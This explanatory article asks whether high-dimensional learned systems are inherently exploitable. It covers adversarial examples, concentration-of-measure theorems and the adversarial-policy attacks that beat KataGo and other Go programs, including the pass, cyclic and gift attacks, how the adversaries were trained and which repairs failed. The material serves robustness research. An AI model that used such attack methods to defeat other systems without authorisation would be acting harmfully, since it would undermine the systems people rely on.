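# Are high-dimensional learned systems inherently exploitable? The theories and the test case of Go

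## What does it mean to call a learned system inherently exploitable?

A learned system is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from fitting a model to data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. An image classifier learns from labelled photographs, and a modern Go program learns from millions of games against itself. Such systems can be very accurate or very strong and still fail when someone chooses inputs to make them fail. Changes to a photograph that a person would not notice can make a good classifier mislabel it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents that beat the strongest public Go program of the day, even though amateurs could beat those opponents.

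Several theories hold that failures of this kind follow from learning in spaces with very many dimensions, rather than from the particulars of one model or training run. The word "inherent" comes from this literature. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody write in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* that "any classifier with some initial constant error is inherently vulnerable" when its inputs come from a certain kind of high-dimensional space. Whether a statement like that is relevant to a Go program depends on what the words mean, and they come from both classification theory, where an attacker alters an input, and game theory, where an attacker picks moves.

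### Classifiers, perturbations and robust accuracy

A classifier is a function h that gives a label to every input x, where x is a list of numbers. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, three per pixel, and so a point in a 3,072-dimensional space. The theory also assumes a true labelling c (for photographs, roughly what a careful human would answer) and a probability distribution D that sets how often each input occurs. The training distribution is the one that produced the examples the classifier learned from, and most theorems assume that test inputs come from it too. The error region is the set of all inputs on which h and c disagree, and the ordinary error rate, or risk, is the probability that an input drawn from D falls in that region. A classifier with a risk of 1% can be wrong on a huge part of the input space if D rarely produces inputs there.

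An adversarial example is an input that somebody has changed slightly, on purpose, so that the model gets it wrong. "Slightly" needs a measure, and three are common:

- Euclidean distance: the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- Maximum distance: the largest change to any single number in the list.
- Hamming distance: how many entries differ, whatever the amount.

The three distance measures can give very different sizes for the same change. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and an attacker shifts all 3,072 numbers in the small picture by 8/255, a barely visible amount. The perturbation size is 0.03 in maximum distance, 1.74 in Euclidean distance and 3,072 in Hamming distance. If the attacker instead changes only one number, from 0 to 1, the size is 1 by all three measures. A system guaranteed to withstand changes that are small by one measure may therefore still be vulnerable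 to changes that are small by another.

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly even after the worst perturbation within a stated size. *VanillaBench* (2026) collects recent figures for models trained to be robust. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes, these models label 82–94% of unaltered images correctly, but only 27–64% when an attacker may change every pixel value by up to 8/255. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs, the ranges are 50–84% for unaltered images and 26–64% when the limit is 4/255. The robust figures come from AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks. They are upper bounds on the true robust accuracy because the attacks can fail to find an adversarial example.

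Training for robustness already looks something like a game. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) states the goal as a minimization wrapped around a maximization: choose the model's parameters θ to minimize the average, over the data, of the largest loss that any allowed perturbation δ can cause. In symbols,

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where y is the correct label of x and L measures how wrong the model's answer is.

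### Three definitions of an adversarial example

The phrase "gets it wrong" is ambiguous. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three definitions in use. When an input x is altered to x′, each definition compares the model's new answer, h(x′), with something different.

| Definition | Condition | What the attacker has achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Changed prediction | h(x′) ≠ h(x) | The model's answer is different from before |
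| Error region | h(x′) ≠ c(x′) | The model's answer is wrong for the altered input |
| Corrupted instance | h(x′) ≠ c(x) | The model's answer is wrong for the original input |

The three definitions agree if the model classified the original input correctly, so h(x) = c(x), and the change was too small to alter the true label, so c(x′) = c(x). In that case h(x), c(x) and c(x′) are all the same label. Accurate classifiers facing tiny changes to photographs nearly satisfy both assumptions, which is why Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, treat the definitions as nearly equivalent in practice. Benchmarks of robust accuracy also assume that the true label is unchanged when they keep the original picture's label as the correct answer.

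In other cases the definitions give different results. Suppose the inputs are long strings of random bits, and the true label is "positive" exactly when twenty particular bits are all 1. (Diochnos and colleagues used rules of this type, called monotone conjunctions, for their comparison.) Suppose also that a classifier has learned the rule perfectly. In a random string about ten of the twenty bits are 0, so an attacker who flips those ten changes the classifier's answer from negative to positive. The altered string is an adversarial example of size ten under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions. Under the error-region definition there are no adversarial examples at any distance, because the classifier labels every string correctly. Diochnos and colleagues stress that a perfect classifier has zero risk under this definition but may have a large risk under the other two.

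They recommend the error-region definition as the default, and define risk under perturbation size r as

Risk_r = Pr[ some x′ within distance r of x has h(x′) ≠ c(x′) ], with x drawn from D.

At r = 0 this is the ordinary error rate. The choice of definition affects which models a theorem covers. An inevitability theorem about error regions applies only to models that already make some errors, whereas one about changed predictions can also cover flawless models, but it counts correct changes of label as failures. For Go, the error-region definition is the only natural one, because a single extra stone can turn a won position into a lost one, and a program that changes its judgement accordingly is correct.

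### Exploitability in games

Go, chess and poker between two players are zero-sum games: what one side gains the other loses. A strategy, or policy, is a rule that gives the probability of each move in each situation. Fix a player's strategy π and let the opponent know it. The opponent's most damaging reply is a best response to π. A minimax strategy is one that does as well as possible against its own best response, and the payoff it secures is the value of the game, v*. Exploitability is the gap between that guarantee and what π secures:

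exploitability(π) = v* − (the payoff of π against a best response).

If the game's two seats differ, we take the average over both. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) and *OpenSpiel* (2019), a software library for games research, both use this convention.

In rock-paper-scissors, if a win counts as +1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0, the value of the game is 0, and the minimax strategy plays each move a third of the time. Suppose a player instead chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each. The best response is always to play paper, which wins against rock (probability 0.5), ties against paper (0.25) and loses to scissors (0.25). It earns an average of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 per game, so the player's strategy has an exploitability of 0.25. Always choosing rock has an exploitability of 1. Against an opponent who picks at random, all of these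 players break even on average, so results against ordinary opponents can fail to show these differences in exploitability.

The same thing happens with learned strategies. Timbers and colleagues used a standard reinforcement-learning method to train an agent in Leduc poker, a toy version of poker small enough for exact calculation. The agent lost 0.72 per game against one strong opponent, but 2.39 per game against best responses (4.78 summed over the two seats), slightly more than a player who moves at random.

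In games that end only in a win or a loss, exploitability is a coarse measure. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one particularly clever line of play with a program that always resigns. Both are maximally exploitable, since a best response beats either every time. The winning line is much harder to find against the strong program, but exploitability does not measure that difficulty. Nobody can compute exploitability for Go either. An exact best response is barely feasible to compute for the simplest tournament form of poker, which has about 10^14 decision points, and Go has around 10^170. Researchers instead train an opponent against the fixed program and measure how often it wins. The fixed program is called the victim, the opponent is the adversary, and the strategy the adversary learns, using only legal moves, is an adversarial policy. The adversary's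 win rate gives only a lower bound on the victim's exploitability, so if the adversary fails, a better one may still exist.

### How the Go programs work

The programs at issue follow AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, introduced at DeepMind. One neural network reads the board and produces two outputs: a policy, meaning a probability for each possible move, and a value, an estimate of how the game will end. A tree search then looks ahead. It grows a tree of future positions one at a time, and at every branching point it follows the move with the highest score. In KataGo, an open-source program of this type, Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives the score of a move as

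V + 1.1 × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N),

where V is the average value found so far beyond that move, P its probability under the policy, and N the number of visits the search has already spent on it. Visits are the number of positions that the program examines before it moves, and they are the usual measure of how hard it thinks. The formula makes the search very selective. After 100 visits, an untried move with a policy probability of 0.001 gets a bonus of about 0.01, while a move with a probability of 0.5 that has already had 50 visits still gets about 0.11. Moves that the network thinks little of have to wait.

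The network starts with random parameters and learns by self-play, in which the program uses search to play both sides of a game. Training then adjusts the network so that its value comes closer to the actual result and its policy closer to the way the search distributed its visits. The improved network plays the next games, and the cycle repeats. KataGo's first main run produced about 4.2 million games in 19 days, with search capped at 600 and later 1,000 visits on the turns used to train the policy. The program meets only opponents that play as it does, and no step computes a best response to its play. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, note that AlphaZero-type search excels in games where both players see everything, such as Go, but cannot minimize exploitability in games with hidden information, such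 as poker.

John Tromp's *The game of Go* states the rules of Go in ten lines. Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty point of a 19-by-19 grid, or pass. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes it from the board. An eye is an empty space that a group encloses. An attacker's stone placed in a one-point eye has no liberties and is removed at once, unless it fills the group's last liberty. The attacker therefore has to fill the group's outside liberties first. A group with two separate eyes is permanently safe, because the attacker cannot fill both at once. The superko rule forbids any move that would recreate an earlier arrangement of the whole board; without it, players could capture and recapture forever. The game ends after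 two passes in a row, and each side counts its stones plus the empty points that only its own stones border.

### Five claims and three scopes

"Exploitable" can now mean several things, and people often switch between meanings when they argue about it. This section separates five claims, in rough order of strength.

| Claim | For a classifier | For a Go program |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | It is wrong on some input | It misjudges some position |
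| Nearness | Most inputs have an error within a small perturbation | Most games are a few legal moves away from such a position |
| Findability | An attacker with realistic means can produce those errors | An adversary can learn to reach such positions |
| Cheapness | The attack takes far less effort or skill than building the model did | The adversary costs a fraction of the victim's training, or is itself a weak player |
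| Persistence | New attacks succeed after retraining or redesign | New adversaries beat the repaired program |

Wang and colleagues assumed from the start that the Go program they attacked had weaknesses, because optimal play in Go is computationally out of reach. They added that these weaknesses might be very hard to find, since self-play tends to expose the obvious ones and train them away. An error is also harmless if no opponent can force the game into the position that the program misjudges.

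The geometric theorems concern how close inputs lie to errors. Diochnos and colleagues proved that if inputs are uniformly random strings of n bits and a classifier errs on 1% of them, then changing about 1.17√n bits is enough to bring half of all inputs into the error region. For n = 10,000, that is about 117 bits. The proof establishes that the errors exist but not which 117 bits to flip, and the number of ways to choose them has more than 270 digits. An attacker needs more than random guessing, such as the ability to query the model and use its responses to guide the search. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, showed that a high-dimensional classifier can withstand large random disturbances and still fail under small ones that are easy to construct. Years of ordinary use without trouble are therefore weak evidence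 that no error lies close by.

A system can satisfy a later row of the table without satisfying every earlier one. For example, an adversary may know a single rare kind of blunder and steer every game towards it, move by move. Findability then holds even though most positions have no error near them. A successful attack on a Go program therefore does not by itself confirm a theorem about nearness.

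A trivial way to beat any imperfect program is to train a better one, so Wang and colleagues recorded how much computing power their adversary used. They also looked for a circle of the rock-paper-scissors kind, in which the adversary beats the victim, the victim beats a human, and the human beats the adversary. Such a circle shows that the adversary wins by exploiting a particular weakness and not through general skill. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, turned the idea into three standards for a robust program, and a program could meet one but not another. Nobody should be able to lure the program into game-losing blunders that a human would avoid. Training an adversary that beats it should take a lot of computing power. And the program should be able to overcome its weaknesses efficiently by searching more during play.

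Persistence is the hardest to establish. If a repaired program beats an old adversary, that shows only that it can withstand the old attack, so the fair test is to train a new adversary against the repaired version. Tseng and colleagues tested three defences this way and all three failed, but that doesn't show that a different defence would also fail.

Each of the five claims also needs a scope. Theorems can cover "every possible system." The bit-string result, for example, holds for any classifier that makes some errors, learned or hand-built, but it achieves this generality by making the narrow assumption that inputs are uniformly random. A claim about "every system trained this way," such as by self-play, needs a mechanism that links the training method to the flaw and evidence that changing the method changes the result. A claim about "every system so far" summarizes experiments, and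 a single robust program would overturn it.

Not every possible Go program is exploitable, because a perfect strategy exists in principle and nobody could exploit it. An argument that Go programs are inherently exploitable therefore has to be about how people build them or how much computation they can use.

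## What went wrong in the Go programs?

Wang and colleagues found two ways to beat KataGo without playing Go well. In one, KataGo ended the game while it was behind on points. In the other, it lost a huge ring-shaped group that a beginner could have saved. KataGo's developer, and later several of the same researchers, tried to repair the second flaw, but new adversaries beat every repaired version.

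### Training an opponent against a frozen program

Wang and colleagues attacked the strongest well-tested KataGo network of mid-2022. Without search it plays like a weak professional, and they estimate that it is superhuman beyond about 128 visits per move. The network was frozen, so it could not learn from its losses. The researchers could feed it any board position and read its outputs, but they chose not to use its internal parameters. Security researchers call this gray-box access, and anyone who can run a copy of a program has at least this much.

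The adversary was a far smaller network that started with random parameters. It learned much as KataGo had, except that it played against the victim rather than against itself. It trained only on data from its own turns, because the aim was to exploit the victim, not to imitate it.

The search also had to change, because a program's own policy predicts its opponent's replies well only in self-play. The adversary's search instead took those replies from the victim's network. The network alone gives the moves the victim would play without searching, so the predictions were only approximate when the victim did search. A more exact version reproduced the victim's whole search at every step, but this multiplied the computation by the number of visits in the victim's search.

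An untrained adversary loses every game to KataGo and learns little from them, so Wang and colleagues used a curriculum of increasingly strong victims. The adversary first played early, weak KataGo networks and moved on once it won more than half of its games. After it reached the final network, the researchers raised the victim's search visits in steps from 1 to 131,072, and the adversary had to win 75% of its games before each step.

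Training the adversary that learned the ring attack took 2,223 GPU-days (days of work by one V100, a data-centre chip), or about 14% of the computing power that Wang and colleagues estimate was used to train KataGo. Tseng and colleagues later gave a higher estimate for KataGo, which lowers the share to 10%. Much of the computing power went to running the victim's deep searches late in the adversary's training. The adversary played only about 1 million training games, compared with KataGo's 57 million.

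### The pass attack

The first adversary took much less compute to train, at 20 GPU-days or 0.13% of KataGo's training. It secured one corner of the board and scattered stones through the rest, which KataGo otherwise controlled. KataGo then passed, and the adversary ended the game by passing too. Under the scoring rules, empty points count as a player's territory only if no opposing stones border them. KataGo therefore lost most of its territory because of the scattered stones, while the adversary kept its corner. The adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo without search.

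Human players would have agreed that the stray stones were dead, meaning that they could not avoid capture, and removed them before counting. KataGo had trained under the scoring rules used in these games, and Wang and colleagues had switched off its optional features for human-style play, which counts against some observers' suspicion that it was only following human custom. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% after its last move, when it was about to lose by an average of 86 points. The adversary's small network predicted the results almost perfectly, so a neural network could judge these positions.

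The pass attack was fragile. Its win rate fell to 15% when KataGo used just 8 visits, and it lost all 1,000 games against a version of KataGo with a hand-written rule that stopped it from passing too early. But the rule created a new weakness. Go has standoffs in which whoever moves first loses stones, and a program that isn't allowed to pass has to move. Another adversary learned to set up these standoffs.

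### The cyclic attack, move by move

Wang and colleagues repeated their training against the patched KataGo, and the new adversary found the cyclic attack. A Go expert on the team analysed a typical game in which KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move:

- By move 10, the adversary had played so poorly that KataGo put its own chance of winning above 90%. A strong human would also have been well ahead.
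- At move 20, the adversary began a small group in one quarter of the board that by normal standards was dead. Elsewhere it stayed near the edges and left the centre to KataGo.
- From move 74, it used these "dead" stones to start an encirclement. Over more than 100 moves KataGo's stones closed into a ring around the small group, while the adversary slowly surrounded the ring from outside.
- At move 189, KataGo could still have saved the ring with one simple move and won by a wide margin. It played elsewhere, and the ring could no longer escape.
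- The game went on for another 109 moves, but KataGo had no way to recover.

In games like this one, KataGo's estimate of its winning chances usually stays above 99% until very late, often until one move before the capture. The expert examined ten games that the adversary lost. It had built a ring or near-ring in all of them, but in four it missed a chance to capture.

The attack kept working when KataGo searched far more deeply. The adversary itself used 600 visits throughout.

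| KataGo's visits per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,048 of 1,048 |
| 4,096 | 973 of 1,000 |
| 1 million | 41 of 50 |
| 10 million | 36 of 50 |

The first row is for KataGo with the passing patch, and the others are for KataGo without it. The patch made little difference, since the adversary won 95.7% of games against the patched version at 4,096 visits. The last two figures are rough because each is based on only 50 games. Still, the adversary won most of the games in which KataGo used 10 million visits per move, which would take more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

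More search helped KataGo against an early version of the adversary. The expert picked ten positions in which KataGo, playing with 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. The final version of the adversary was trained against deeper searches, and its traps took longer to play out. The average number of moves between KataGo's last chance and the capture grew from 6.4 to 8.4. Wang and colleagues then took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at 1 million visits and gave it 1 billion. It chose a losing move in all five.

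### A weak player and a widely shared flaw

One of the researchers, a Go novice, played the cyclic adversary twice and won by 36.5 and 65.5 points. On the public server KGS, the adversary played more than 2,300 games and settled at around 17 kyu, a beginner's rank. In these games its search predicted KataGo's replies rather than a human's, which may have made it lose more often. Wang and colleagues doubt that this made a large difference, because the adversary did not do well even against some other versions of KataGo.

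People can carry out the attack without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned it from game records and won 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked KataGo bot on KGS. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, a handicap that would make a professional practically certain to win. Other players have reproduced the attack against several programs, including FineArt and Sai.

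Without retraining, the adversary also beat programs it had not trained against, winning 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. Even the best humans almost never beat these programs. The low rates probably understate how much of the flaw the programs share, because the adversary was still predicting KataGo's moves, and Pelrine beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits by adapting the same plan. Timbers and colleagues had meanwhile used a similar training method to attack a copy of AlphaZero. According to Wang and colleagues, they won 90% of games against it without search and 65% at 800 visits.

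### Training on examples of the attack

In December 2022 KataGo's developer, David Wu, began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. He had chosen many of these positions by hand, including pairs that differed only in details such as the number of liberties. By May 2023 the original adversary won 5.9% of games against the new network without search, and none of 400 games when the network searched with 1,600 visits.

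Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, for 1,155 GPU-days, and its win rate rose to 47% at 4,096 visits. The adversary still won by capturing a ring, now at the middle of one side instead of in a corner. It improved much more slowly than it had against the original KataGo, so the repair had at least increased the compute needed for an attack.

Tseng and colleagues then trained two adversaries against a KataGo network from December 2023, which had received more than three times as much of this special training. One adversary found another cyclic attack that won 65% of games at 4,096 visits.

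The other adversary found a new attack, the gift attack. KataGo plays a stone next to one of its own, which lets the adversary capture both. Normally KataGo could then capture one stone back. But the adversary has arranged the board so that this recapture would repeat an earlier position, which the superko rule forbids, so one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo's network receives an input that marks the moves forbidden by superko, and the gift would have gained KataGo nothing even without the rule. The attack won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, though Tseng and colleagues rate this network as superhuman at just 64. Its win rate dropped sharply beyond about 1,000 visits.

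In February 2024 Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. By May the cyclic attack's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attack lost all 200 test games. Tseng and colleagues then trained another cyclic adversary, which builds a larger, oblong ring. It won 75% of games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. It needed 293 GPU-days of additional training, compared with 1,098 for the cyclic attack on the December network. Tseng and colleagues attribute the shorter training to a simpler curriculum and luck, and don't think the newer network was easier to exploit.

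### Nine rounds of attack and defence

A handful of hand-picked positions may have been too few. For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues went back to the 2022 network and automated the contest between victim and adversary. The victim went through nine rounds of training. In each round, it played 18% of its games against the current adversary and the rest against itself, until its results against that adversary stopped improving. The adversary then trained against the improved victim.

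Each new victim soon won more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against the adversary it had trained on, and it also beat the earlier ones. It remained superhuman, only slightly weaker than the original KataGo in ordinary games. But the adversary from the ninth round, which no later victim trained against, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Its ring enclosed a small diamond-shaped group, a difference that hardly matters to a human defender.

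That adversary had trained against the intermediate victims, so Tseng and colleagues also trained two that had not. Both found cyclic attacks. One covered the board with stones that KataGo could capture on its next move, and the other opened by passing several times. They won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits, but only about 5% at 4,096 visits. The defence therefore made the program harder to beat when it searched deeply, at least for attackers without that training.

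Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days and training the victims took 282, so finding a new attack took about 18 times as much compute as blocking a known one. But the defender still has to block every attack, because one that works is enough to beat it.

### A different kind of network

All the programs known to share the flaw probably used convolutional networks, which process the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. Wu had suggested that this design caused the flaw. Tseng and colleagues tested the idea by training a vision transformer from scratch through self-play. In this type of network, every part of the board can directly affect every other part. At 65,536 visits, the program reached about the level of a top professional and won two of three games against professionals.

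Without retraining, the original adversary beat the transformer in 2.5% of games at 512 visits, about as often as it had beaten ELF OpenGo. After 409 GPU-days of further training, an adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer by hand at that setting, and found this the easiest of the new attacks to carry out. The transformer became vulnerable early in its training and remained vulnerable as it grew stronger.

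The error seems to depend on the presence of a ring of stones. On an 11-by-11 board where Black was winning, the transformer with 512 visits gave White an 80% chance of winning. When the researchers changed one stone to break the ring, the estimate correctly fell to 1.7%. The transformer's error rules out convolution as the sole cause, though a deeper transformer might still do better. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025) presents a hybrid of the convolutional and transformer designs, also cited by Tseng and colleagues, that was more robust on a set of cyclic positions but still vulnerable.

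The table compares the main attacks on the repaired programs. For each attack, it gives the computing power used to create the adversary, counting what was used for any earlier adversary it started from, as a share of the computing power used to train the victim.

| Program attacked | Attack | Cost | Win rate (victim's visits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Cyclic | 13% | 47% (4,096); 17.5% (100,000) |
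| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 13% | 65% (4,096); 27% (65,536) |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 6% | 91% (512) |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 9% | 75% (4,096); 56% (65,536) |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, ninth adversary | 26% | 59% (4,096); 42% (65,536) |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, many capturable stones | 5% | 81% (512); 4% (4,096) |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 467% | 78% (65,536) |

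The transformer's figure looks unusual because the transformer was trained for only 563 GPU-days. The additional training needed to beat it took less than that.

### KataGo since May 2024

The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024, and KataGo has improved a great deal since then. Its training site lists strong new networks from March and April 2026. The site's ratings come only from games between KataGo networks, so they cannot show whether a cyclic attack still works. The 2022 network was also the strongest of its day by such ratings. AI Sensei, a commercial Go service, reports in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that KataGo has also released transformer networks, which misread complicated fights less often. That is encouraging, but ordinary complicated fights differ from rings that an adversary has built on purpose. The win rates above are for programs from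 2022 to 2024 and may not hold for today's.

### Six facts to be explained

Any theory of these failures has to account for the following:

1. The adversaries used only legal moves. They could not alter the victim's input directly, and had to reach each misjudged position through a game in which the victim chose half the moves.
2. The adversaries were weak players. The original cyclic adversary beat a superhuman program and lost to a novice.
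3. Programs that different teams had built and trained separately shared the flaw, and so did a program with a different type of network. People could learn the attack as a general plan and adapt it to each of them.
4. The strongest cyclic attacks survived searches far deeper than superhuman play requires. Other attacks, including the pass and gift attacks, faded quickly as search increased.
5. Repairs stopped the attacks they had trained on but not new variants, even when a human would see little difference between the two.
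6. The cyclic attack was hard to find. KataGo had been in public use since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited it this way before. Simple scripted attacks, such as copying KataGo's moves in mirror image, failed once it searched even a little. The adversary itself trained for several hundred GPU-days before it began to beat KataGo at high visits.

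## Does high-dimensional geometry put an error near every input?

The simplest argument from dimension is about linear classifiers. A linear classifier multiplies each number in the input by a weight, adds up the products to get a score, and chooses its answer by whether the score exceeds a threshold. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, calculated how far an attacker can push the score when no number may change by more than ε. The attacker raises the score most by adding ε to every number with a positive weight and subtracting ε from every number with a negative weight. If the input has n numbers and the weights have an average size of m, the score rises by ε × m × n.

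Suppose the input is a 32-by-32 colour picture, with 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, and the attacker may change each by 8/255. If every weight has size m, the attacker can raise the score by about 96m. Whether that is a lot depends on how much the score varies between ordinary pictures. If pixel values varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.25, the score's standard deviation would be 0.25 × m × √3,072, or about 14m, so the attack would move the score by about seven standard deviations. With only ten inputs, it would move the score by 0.4 standard deviations. The attack's effect grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while ordinary variation grows only with the square root of that number, because independent variations partly cancel. Random changes of the same size as the attacker's also partly cancel, and typically move the score by only 1.7m. These figures are only illustrative,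 because neighbouring pixels in real pictures are far from independent.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried the attack on a linear classifier trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It got 1.6% of the original pictures wrong, and 99% after changes of 0.25 per pixel, which leave the digits easy for people to read. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the common designs behave almost linearly because this makes them easier to train. They computed which direction of change in each pixel would increase a network's loss, and moved every pixel by ε in that direction. This one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method, gave one network an error rate of 89.4% on handwritten digits. Training on such examples cut the rate to 17.9% for a network of the same kind. Attacks that take several steps later defeated this defence, as Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) recount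 in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*

The linear argument explains why common models are fragile, but it does not show that every model must be. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that a large enough network can represent functions that resist these attacks, although training may not find them. The theorems in the rest of this section apply to any classifier but depend on assumptions about the data.

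### Why a half-sphere's neighbourhood covers almost everything

The theorems rest on concentration of measure, the fact that in many high-dimensional spaces almost every point lies close to any set that is not very small. This is easiest to see on the unit sphere, the set of all points at distance 1 from the origin in n-dimensional space. The squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is about 1/√n in size, or 0.32 in 10 dimensions and 0.03 in 1,000. If we call one point the north pole, a random point's height above the equator is one of its coordinates. In high dimensions, almost the whole surface therefore lies close to the equator, wherever we put the pole.

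The ε-expansion of the sphere's southern half is that half plus every point within a distance ε of it, measured along the surface. In high dimensions, a thin strip beyond the equator contains almost all of the northern half, so the expansion covers nearly the whole sphere even when ε is small. The table shows the share covered when ε is 0.1, next to a lower bound that Shafahi and colleagues use. For comparison, two random points are typically about 1.57 apart along the surface.

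| Dimensions | Share within 0.1 of a half-sphere | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 61% | 40% |
| 100 | 84% | 62% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 99.6% |

A classifier's regions could be half-spheres, long tentacles or millions of separate specks. The isoperimetric inequality covers all of these shapes. In its familiar form, a sphere has the smallest surface area of all shapes that enclose a given volume. In Paul Lévy's version, which applies to the surface of a sphere, a half-sphere gains the least area of all sets that cover half the surface when each is expanded by the same distance.

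### The theorem for any classifier on the sphere

Shafahi and colleagues apply this to inputs that lie on the unit sphere in n dimensions. The classifier gives every point of the sphere one label. The theorem concerns one class, c, and uses three quantities:

- f_c is the fraction of the sphere that the classifier labels c. The theorem requires this to be at most one half, which can fail for at most one class.
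- V_c is the highest probability density of class c anywhere, divided by the density of an even spread over the whole sphere. A class spread evenly over the sphere has V_c = 1, and a class spread evenly over half of it has V_c = 2.
- ε is the distance, along the surface, that the attacker may move a point.

Draw a random point x from class c. The probability that x is misclassified, or that a point within ε of it has a label other than c, is at least

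1 − V_c × √(π/8) × exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2),

where √(π/8) is about 0.63. The proof has four steps:

1. The classifier labels at most half of the sphere c, so the region with other labels covers at least half.
2. By the isoperimetric inequality, the ε-expansion of that outside region is at least as large as the ε-expansion of a half-sphere. It therefore covers at least 1 − 0.63 × exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2) of the sphere.
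3. A point of class c is safe only if it has the label c and lies more than ε from every other label. Safe points must therefore lie outside the expansion, where at most 0.63 × exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2) of the sphere remains.
4. Class c may be denser there than elsewhere, but its density never exceeds V_c times the even spread. The probability that x is safe is thus at most V_c times the remaining fraction.

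For a class spread evenly over the sphere and a distance of 0.1, the bound is 40% in 10 dimensions and 99.6% in 1,000. The 40% bound is uninformative because a classifier that assigns label c to at most half the sphere must already misclassify at least half of this class. A better example has two classes, each spread evenly over its own half of the sphere. A perfect classifier then exists, V_c is 2, and the bound in 1,000 dimensions is 99.2%.

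In this example, every successful attack on the perfect classifier moves the point across the true border between the classes, and the classifier labels the new point correctly. The attack still counts as a success because the theorem uses the corrupted-instance definition. The theorem therefore shows that almost every input is near a border between labels, but not necessarily near an error.

The bound remains useful even when a class is spread quite unevenly. If the class density peaks at a million times that of an even spread (V_c = 10^6), the distance at which the theorem guarantees 99% in 1,000 dimensions rises only from 0.09 to 0.19, because the exponential term quickly offsets a constant factor.

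The theorem gives no guarantee at small distances if the peak V_c grows exponentially with dimension. If V_c = exp(an) for some positive constant a, the bound is roughly 1 − 0.63 × exp(n(a − ε²/2)). When ε is below √(2a), the exponent is positive and the bound falls below zero as n grows. With a = 0.05, this happens at every distance below about 0.32.

Even simple data can have such peaks. Suppose a class is spread evenly over a cap that reaches 60 degrees from its centre. In three dimensions the cap covers a quarter of the sphere, but in 1,000 dimensions it covers only about one part in 10^64, so V_c is about 10^64. The theorem then guarantees no errors nearby until ε reaches about 0.54 radians, or 31 degrees. A classifier can come close to this limit by labelling the surrounding half-sphere c, which leaves a gap of 30 degrees between the edge of the cap and the nearest other label. Every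 point of the class is then safe from smaller moves, in any number of dimensions.

### Pictures in a cube

Pixel values between 0 and 1 put pictures in a cube rather than on a sphere, and no single shape in the cube plays the part of the half-sphere. Shafahi and colleagues get around this by mapping Gaussian random points into the cube. In Gaussian space the sets that expand least are half-spaces, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary, and the mapping shrinks distances by a factor of at least √(2π). Let U_c be the highest density of class c, where an even spread over the whole cube has density 1. If the classifier gives the class at most half of the cube, the probability that a random point of the class is misclassified or attackable within Euclidean distance ε is at least

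1 − U_c × exp(−πε²) / (2πε).

This is the form given by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, who corrected a misprint in the exponent.

The dimension affects which distances count as small, although it does not appear in the formula. For a class spread evenly over half of the cube, the guarantee at distance 1 is 98.6%. The diagonal of the cube is √n, or about 55 for a picture with 3,072 numbers, so a distance of 1 is small. In a three-dimensional cube, it would be more than half of the diagonal. A companion theorem covers attackers who may change a few entries by any amount. For the same class, changing 136 of the 3,072 entries is enough for a 99% guarantee.

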